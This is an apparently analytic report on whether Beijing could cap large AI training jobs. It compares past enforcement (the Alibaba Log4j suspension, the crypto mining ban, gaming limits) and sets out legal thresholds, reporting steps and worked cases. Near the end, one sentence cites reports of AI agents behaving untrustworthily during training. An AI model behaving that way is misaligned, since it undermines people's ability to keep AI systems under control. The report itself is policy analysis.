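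MIIT responded by suspending Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information about cybersecurity threats. Ma (2021) reported in *MIIT suspends Alibaba Cloud as cybersecurity partner* that the ministry also faulted the company for not effectively supporting its work on threats and security flaws. The Hindu added that MIIT would reassess the partnership after that period. According to Ma (2021) in *Sources*, the news came from unnamed sources and an internal MIIT document that a Chinese newspaper had obtained.

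It isn't clear that Alibaba Cloud broke a binding rule. Ng (2021), in *China's MIIT Suspends Partnership With Alibaba Cloud for Six Months*, wrote that the Data Security Law required a report within two days, and relayed a claim that Alibaba Cloud took 15 days. But the two-day deadline is in separate rules on security flaws, which took effect that September, and it applies to flaws in a company's own products. Log4j was Apache's product, though Alibaba Cloud may have used it in its own services. Alibaba Cloud said it hadn't realised at first how serious the flaw was. The engineer had followed security researchers' normal practice of telling the people who can fix the software.

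The penalty was light. None of these reports mentions a fine or any threat to Alibaba Cloud's telecom licence. The suspension was embarrassing and may have worried government customers, but Alibaba still leads the AI cloud market by a wide margin. MIIT could not easily have imposed a much harsher penalty, because closing the country's largest cloud would have hurt many Chinese businesses. It would face the same constraint if Alibaba failed to report a training job.

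MIIT also found out only because other people knew about the flaw. If Alibaba trained a large model on its own chips and didn't report it, there might be no one else to tell the ministry. The failure to report the flaw was a single incident and looks more like an oversight than defiance, so it is weak evidence of how often large providers withhold information. Large providers probably also learned from it to report sooner.

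### Would a training cap be easier to enforce?

| | Mining ban | Gaming limit | Log4j report | Cap on large training jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Thousands of miners | Game companies, for roughly 300 million minors | One cloud company | Probably a few dozen developers and their suppliers |
| What officials can see | Power use and traffic to mining pools | Log-ins under verified names | Nothing until someone discloses the flaw | Large clusters, but not what they are doing |
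| Gain from breaking the rule | Coins that are easy to sell | More playing time | None that is obvious | A more capable model |
| Local governments' interest | Tax and power sales, against energy targets | Little | Little | Investment, AI companies and use of local computing centres |

The main reason to expect better results with AI is that there are few targets. Officials had to look for miners at thousands of addresses in Jiangsu alone, while few Chinese companies can assemble 10,000 AI chips. These companies also have more to lose than a miner with a warehouse, because they need licences, investors and government approval for their public chatbots.

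AI training is harder to recognise than Bitcoin mining. A Bitcoin machine can only mine, so an inspector who finds one running has found a violation. An AI chip has many lawful uses, and under a cap even training would be lawful below the limit. An inspector would need usage records as well as a visit to establish how large a job was.

The financial incentives also differ. Chinese miners still earn about $3.5 million a day, or roughly $1.3 billion a year, based on Philpot's figures of 115 exahashes per second and a little over $30 a day for each thousandth of an exahash. They can sell the coins without telling anyone where they mined them. A developer that breaks a training cap normally has to release the model to earn money from it, and the authorities can then ask how it was trained. They lose that opportunity if the company uses the model only internally. Game companies had much less reason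 to resist, since Tencent said in 2021 that players under 16 brought in only 2.6% of its game revenue in China.

Local governments might be a bigger obstacle than they were with cryptocurrency mining. Beijing regarded mining as a waste of electricity, yet some local governments still tolerated it. But Beijing is urging the provinces to build AI computing centres and fill them with customers, so an official who reported a large training job could lose an investment that the central government had encouraged.

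People who think these cases show strong state capacity can point to June 2021, when the state shut down most of China's cryptocurrency mining industry, then the world's largest, in a few weeks. Sceptics see the shutdown as a typical Chinese government campaign, which starts forcefully and fades when officials turn to other matters. Miners were back within months, if they ever left, and in 2026 the central agencies were still ordering the provinces to find and close them.

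The mining data support both views, because the views concern different abilities. Beijing can shut down large, visible sites very quickly once it makes them a priority, but it has been much worse at keeping them shut. The Xinjiang mines suggest that this was true even of sites too big to hide. The gaming limit may have lasted better because companies apply it automatically at every log-in, so it doesn't depend on officials staying interested.

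A campaign against mining can also work even if it starts late, because a mine that has run illegally for a year stops producing coins when officials cut its power. DeepSeek-V3's training took about eight weeks, and if officials cut the power after a job like that had finished, the developer would still have the model.

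## What would Beijing need in order to cap large training jobs?

To cap large training jobs, Beijing would need a compute threshold, a way to add up one developer's usage across suppliers, a duty on companies that train on their own chips, and an agency in charge. No Chinese law, national standard or official draft appears to set such a threshold or to make providers report large training jobs. Beijing does already have some of the tools for a cap, since it licenses providers, makes them verify their customers and regulates their bills. It would also have to want a cap, but its policy in 2026 is to get more and larger clusters built.

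### The search for a threshold

China still has no national AI law, more than three years after the State Council announced that it would work toward one. The announcement came a few months after ChatGPT appeared, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The National People's Congress, China's legislature, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but nobody has published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

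The State Council's plan for 2026 calls for faster work on a comprehensive AI law and for legislation on computing power, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported. The Chinese wording, which Legal Daily quotes, suggests that a compute law would more likely deal with supply than with limits such as a cap. The State Council wants laws that "safeguard" (保障) data, compute and algorithms as shared inputs to AI, and laws that "regulate" (规范) important applications.

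In November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, repeated both promises and added safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, Caixin reported. Those standards could cover training, but Wang gave no details.

Other documents from 2026 regulate AI by what people use it for, or by how many people use it.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force | Support for AI and general risk monitoring |
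| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance, issued in September | Risk categories, with new attention to AI agents and robots |
| Standard on the security classification of AI applications | Draft, open for comment until September 2027 | Applications |
| Opinions on data rules for AI | Draft, published in November | Data, privacy, trade secrets and copyright |
| Provincial and city AI regulations | Several drafts under review | Risk of each application |

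The governance framework is the most likely place for a technical threshold because the authorities have revised it every year. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that version 2.0, from 2025, added wider effects such as job losses, and that version 3.0 covers autonomous agents separately. Wen did not mention limits on training when describing the three versions. The framework isn't binding, but Wen expects regulators to judge companies against it.

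The draft standard has an unusually long comment period of 14 months, as China Briefing notes, so it is unlikely to produce binding limits soon. The data opinions, which Sina carried, come from the National Data Administration and are meant to help AI companies innovate.

The local drafts from Jiangsu, Guangdong, Hangzhou and several other places grade AI mainly by the risk of its application, according to the state news magazine Liaowang. Dong Yulan, a Hangzhou planning official, told the magazine that the level of supervision should depend on the setting, how intelligent the system is and a prior risk assessment.

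Chinese regulators use numerical thresholds for AI. Draft rules on chatbots that imitate people would require a security assessment once a service passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. A model still in training has no users, so a user threshold cannot limit training.

### How close the scholars' drafts come

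The nearest thing to a Chinese compute threshold is in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an unofficial draft law from March 2024 that CSET translated. It proposes a category of "critical AI" with extra duties. Under Article 50, a foundation model counts as critical once its compute, number of parameters and extent of use are high enough. The draft gives no numbers and doesn't specify whether the compute is for training a model or running it.

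The article also seems to require a model to reach all three levels. A developer can calculate compute and parameters before training starts, but learns the scale of use only after release. If so, the largest training job in China would not produce critical AI until many people used the model.

Developers and providers of critical AI would have to appoint a person responsible for safety and assess risks at least once a year. Providers would have to register within seven working days after officials told them their AI was critical. None of these duties would require permission before training.

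The group included an engineer from CAICT, MIIT's research institute, so at least one person there has worked on a law that counts compute, but that doesn't make it the ministry's position.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led an earlier proposal, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It would create a dedicated AI regulator and a licence for high-risk AI activities, according to Legal 500. The licence could cap large training jobs if they counted as high-risk.

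Zhejiang University published a newer expert draft of 99 articles in September 2026. Sun Xiaoxia, a legal scholar there, told Red Star News that AI risk may come from a mismatch among a system's capability, its intelligence and its task, and that restriction alone is not the answer. Scholars told Caixin that the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures to complete in advance. A training permit would add another such procedure.

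One hint of official interest comes from a Chinese version of an American news story on compute thresholds. In September 2024, it reported that China's government was also considering measuring computing power to decide which AI systems need safeguards. The Chinese version doesn't name an agency or a document, and the reporter may have been thinking of the scholars' draft, released six months earlier.

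### Published rules and private instructions

A published cap would probably have to come from above MIIT. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a new kind of permit through its own rules. The legislature can create one by law, and the State Council can do so by regulation or, when the need is pressing, by decision. A State Council decision would be the quickest route and would not have to wait for the AI law.

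MIIT could do more by itself if it only wanted information, because it could use a licence condition to require cloud providers to report large reservations. It would have weaker legal authority to use such a condition to make the providers' customers seek permission, because that would come close to creating a new permit.

Officials could also instruct a few companies directly instead of publishing a rule. The Cyberspace Administration reportedly did this in September 2025, when it told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Officials could similarly tell companies not to start training jobs above a certain size. Such an instruction could also cover clusters that companies own, because it would depend on the agency's general influence over the companies and not on a telecom licence.

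A private instruction has drawbacks for the state too. Smaller developers and compute lessors might never hear of it, and a company that did could not be sure exactly what it prohibited. Developers would have trouble appealing against an order that the state didn't officially acknowledge. Foreign governments could not check it, which would matter if Beijing wanted to offer a cap as part of an international agreement. Such an instruction could already exist without outsiders knowing, though there is no public sign of one.

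### The steps of a cap

| Step | What already exists | What a new rule would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the threshold | Card-hours on bills; chip models in surveys | A number in FLOP, with official speeds for each chip |
| Add up a customer's usage | One registration code per company; ownership records at banks and state agencies | A national tally and a definition of affiliates |
| Give notice before a large reservation | Nothing | A duty on providers, and on companies that own clusters |
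| Report to a named agency | Annual licence reports; facility data on the China Computing Platform | One agency and a deadline |
| Check the job | Inspections of licensees; power and network records | A duty to keep chip readings; access for independent inspectors |
| Suspend service | Providers can cut off any account | Authority to order it when the customer's only breach is the size of the job |
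| Hear appeals | Administrative review and lawsuits | A decision within days |

The US and EU have set compute thresholds for training, but neither has made developers get permission to exceed them. The revoked US order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, and developers who exceed it must notify the European Commission and manage the model's risks. China would go further than either if it required approval before large training jobs could start.

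One reason to act early, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, is that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities that nobody has observed in existing ones. The paper is about law in general, but the argument would apply equally to a Chinese regulator who didn't want to wait for a model's release.

Rule-makers also have to decide whether to limit total operations or operations per second. The US order had a threshold of 10²⁶ total operations for a training job and a separate threshold for clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) described the first threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, which is a common mistake.

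China could enforce a limit on cluster size more easily than one on training jobs, because officials already register facilities and ask how many chips they contain. They would not have to work out what the chips were doing. But a cluster limit would also block lawful uses such as running chatbots, and it would contradict MIIT's plan to build clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

The inspection step would need the most new law. Zhang and colleagues propose letting officials question companies, copy their contracts and account books, visit sites where they suspect violations, and seize equipment used for illegal AI development. Those powers would be enough to enforce a cap, but MIIT's current inspection powers are much narrower.

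The same draft lets officials place a computing facility under another operator if its operation becomes seriously risky. The stated purpose is to keep the facility running, not to stop a dangerous training job.

### One developer, 10,000 chips, one month

Suppose China capped training jobs without a permit at 10²⁵ FLOP and required 30 days' notice before any reservation that could reach the cap. A developer wants to rent 10,000 H100-class chips for 30 days from one licensed cloud. The job would use 7.2 million chip-hours, or about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is just over the cap.

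Under the rules in December 2026, the provider would verify the company's name, sign a contract and send an accurate bill. Nobody would have to tell MIIT. The provincial administration might see the bill later in a spot test, and a city with a system like Xiamen's might see the customer's name and rented capacity within a day.

With a cap, the same reservation would go through these steps:

1. The provider calculates the possible FLOP from the chip type, number and dates. It sends the agency the result with the developer's registration code and stated purpose.
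2. The agency adds any compute that the developer and its affiliates have reserved elsewhere for the same model.
3. The developer applies for a permit, reduces the job or shows that it won't be training a model.
4. If the job starts without a permit, the provider keeps a running total. At 40% utilisation, the job reaches half the cap on day 15 and 80% on day 24.
5. The job would reach the cap on day 30, so the provider has about six days after the 80% warning to check the figures and suspend service.
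6. The developer can appeal.

Most of the value is in the advance notice, because a monthly report could arrive after the training was over.

The reservation's estimated compute exceeds the cap by only 2%, and a developer could reasonably dispute that result because the estimate from card-hours was about 20% too high for DeepSeek-V3. The agency could ask for reports on jobs well below the cap and measure actual chip activity for any job that came near it. The choice of chip matters even more, since the same reservation on H20s would allow only about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

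Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a suspended job can resume later from the last copy. But the rule would have to state whether a developer could take that partly trained model and finish training it elsewhere.

The existing appeal process is too slow for this case. A Chinese authority normally has up to 60 days to decide an administrative review, and the order usually stays in force in the meantime. The developer's 30-day reservation would run out first. A mistaken suspension that idled 10,000 chips would cost $480,000 a day, assuming a price of $2 per card-hour.

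### The same job at two providers

Now suppose the developer can't find 10,000 available chips at one cloud and rents 5,000 from each of two. Each provider correctly calculates about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the cap, so neither has to give notice.

The agency needs a lower threshold for reports than for permits. If providers reported every reservation that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 700,000 H100 card-hours, both halves would appear under the developer's registration code. The number of reports would be manageable. Customers rented roughly 1.4 to 2.7 billion card-hours in 2025, by the two estimates in the section on market shares. If all of those hours had gone to reservations of exactly this size, providers would have filed 2,000 to 3,900 reports that year. The real number would be far lower, because much of the compute goes to inference and small jobs.

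A developer's compute use at two clouds should be added together only if both are running parts of the same training job. The developer may instead be training two separate models, or training at one cloud and running a chatbot at the other. The agency would have to ask the developer which it is and check the answer against network traffic records from both providers. At present no one has the authority to combine those records.

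If two subsidiaries signed the contracts, the agency would also need a rule on how much shared ownership makes two companies count as one. When unrelated companies develop a model together, the agency would have to rely mainly on requiring them to declare the project.

### When the provider is also the developer

In the last version of the case, a cloud company uses 10,000 of its own chips to train its own model. The calculation is the same, but there is no reservation, outside customer or bill. The company's engineers assign the chips through an internal system. A duty that applied only to cloud services would not cover the job.

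A cap would therefore have to apply to whoever controls the chips, whether or not they rent them out. The company would send the notice itself, and its internal scheduling records would replace the bill. This would need a new legal basis outside telecom licensing, such as the AI law Beijing has been promising.

A provider has a conflict of interest when it has to report its own training jobs. If the agency stops one, the provider could lose months of work and fall behind its rivals, whereas it loses some revenue if the agency stops a customer's job. The same managers might be responsible for both developing the model and reporting it.

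A company can partly separate those roles. Caixin reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had set up a separate safety department for large models to control the risks of agents. A department like that could also send training reports to the state. But it would still answer to ByteDance's management, so a regulator would want evidence that the company doesn't control.

Such evidence is split among several sources. The facility register shows where a company has enough chips for a large job, the power supplier knows how much electricity the site uses, and chip sellers know what they delivered. If the company reported no large job but a site drew nearly full power for a month, officials could ask why. They still couldn't tell training from inference without more frequent power readings or access to the chips.

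Suspension is harder too. An outside provider can switch off a customer, but here the agency would have to order the company to stop its own work and then check that it had. Cutting the electricity would work, as it did against crypto mines, but could also cut off service to thousands of cloud customers who rely on the same building.

### Arguments about feasibility

Heim and colleagues argue for regulating AI through compute providers, which would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. Chinese providers already keep billing records and refuse unverified customers, so two of these four roles would need relatively little new work.

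The small number of firms also helps, but a list of only the big clouds would leave out other sites that can host large training jobs. Zhejiang's new computing centre, for example, has a cluster with 13,000 petaFLOPS in use, roughly equal to 13,000 H100s. An executive at Zhejiang Computing Technology, a local compute company, told Zhejiang Daily that this is enough to pretrain two of the latest DeepSeek models at once. The executive didn't say how long that would take, but the cluster could host the 10,000-chip job above. The agency would need to include every site of that size, which it could find in the facility register.

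Some companies would resist a cap. After the draft rules on human-like chatbots came out, Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm, wrote that they imposed very heavy duties and predicted that AI companies would object collectively, in a commentary translated in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. A cap would affect far fewer companies than those rules, so its supporters could argue that it spares the small firms that complain most about compliance costs. But the affected companies have the best access to officials, and they could argue that a cap helps their American competitors.

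A more specific objection concerns commercial secrecy. If a rival learned that a developer had just reserved 10,000 chips, it could infer when a new model is coming and roughly how large it might be. Heim and colleagues consider confidentiality a critical challenge for their own proposal. Zhang and colleagues would forbid officials from disclosing trade secrets, which addresses leaks from the agency.

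The cloud provider sold the reservation, so a notice with only the name, chips and dates would give it no new information. Asking what the developer is training is risky, especially when the provider makes competing models. The developer could send that information directly to the agency.

Three agencies could each claim responsibility for a cap, but none has all the necessary records. MIIT has the licences and the facility data, while the Cyberspace Administration reviews chatbots and has registered more than 700 generative AI models. The planning commission speaks for the government on the AI law. Zhang and colleagues would leave supervision with several departments and add a body to coordinate them, which might preserve the problem. The Academy of Social Sciences' dedicated regulator would make it clearer who is in charge, but it would have to start without MIIT's staff or data.

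The mining ban shows that Chinese agencies can work together when the leadership makes something a priority, since eleven of them signed the 2021 notice. A cap would need the same cooperation every month for years, even when the leadership was paying no attention.

The most serious objection is still that large owned clusters probably run more of the biggest training jobs than rented compute does, and the existing meters are weakest there. Supporters of a cap can reply that the owners are few and well known, so inspectors could visit all of them. That answers the enforcement problem well, but most of the cap's effect would then come from directly supervising a few companies, and relatively little from cloud licences and real-name rules.

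### Does Beijing want a cap?

MIIT's five-year plan of September 2026 calls for the "orderly" deployment of clusters of 10,000 chips, 100,000 chips and more. It treats computing for inference separately, which suggests that MIIT expects the large clusters to be used heavily for training. The plan also links automated monitoring with matching supply and demand, Securities Times reported. MIIT is building the monitoring system to reduce idle compute, though a regulator could also use it to limit training.

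Local governments are following this lead. Sichuan is offering public money, financing and green electricity to attract telecom operators and leading model developers to build clusters of at least 10,000 chips. Under Hangzhou's draft AI regulation, the city would address its shortage of compute by cooperating with other regions, according to the local newspaper Daily Business.

The state also subsidises rented compute through vouchers (算力券), which reduce what companies pay for it. Yicai reported that in August 2026 MIIT told companies that help others adopt AI to make good use of the vouchers, and encouraged these companies to connect with the China Computing Platform. Shanghai offers vouchers for compute, models and training text. According to STAR Market Daily, MIIT's plan for AI start-ups uses the same national platform to pool computing resources and offer them cheaply.

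Vouchers are weaker evidence about large training jobs than the cluster plans. They mostly help small companies, which often need less than 10 petaFLOPS, or about ten H100s, according to Zhejiang Daily. A government could subsidise these companies and still restrict the handful of developers that use 10,000 chips. It would be much stranger to encourage those developers to build larger clusters and then forbid them to use the clusters for large models.

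At a press conference in July 2026, the planning commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, cited trillion-parameter models from DeepSeek and Moonshot as signs of progress in Chinese innovation, according to IT Home. The commission also promised there to speed up the AI law.

Public calls in China for a limit on training compute are hard to find. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily that legislation should put innovation and development first, and he wants compute to flow more freely. The experts quoted in an October 2026 article in Procuratorate Daily asked for rules on training data, labels for AI content and legal liability. The article opens with OpenAI's decision in August to slow the scaling of its models because of growing risks, but none of the experts proposes that China do the same. One of them, law professor Liu Yanhong, wants AI law to cover the whole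 chain "from data to algorithm to content", which leaves out compute. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, argues that demands for early, strict and comprehensive regulation are dominated by anxiety about risk.

Some Chinese scientists favour limits on the most advanced AI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed an international statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The statement sets no compute threshold and does not propose a Chinese law.

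The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) warned that lenient Chinese regulators could let the rules fall so far behind the technology that accidents or even disasters follow. If she is right, a serious accident could change Beijing's priorities faster than any argument about thresholds. Liaowang already cites recent disclosures of untrustworthy behaviour by AI agents during training as a reason to make AI more explainable and predictable, so that people stay in control of it.

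An international agreement might give Beijing another motive. Xinhua reported that in November 2026 leaders of the legislature's Standing Committee reviewed a decision to approve the agreement creating a World AI Cooperation Organization. The report gives no sign that the agreement limits training. But if Beijing wanted other countries to accept limits, it would have to show that it could enforce them at home, using a published threshold and records that outsiders could check.

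Beijing might also restrict large training jobs for economic reasons. Chips are scarce, and Zhang and colleagues want the state to guide how the country allocates compute. If officials decided that too many companies were training similar models, they could direct chips to a few chosen developers. That would limit everyone else's training without a FLOP threshold, but the chosen developers could train larger models than before.
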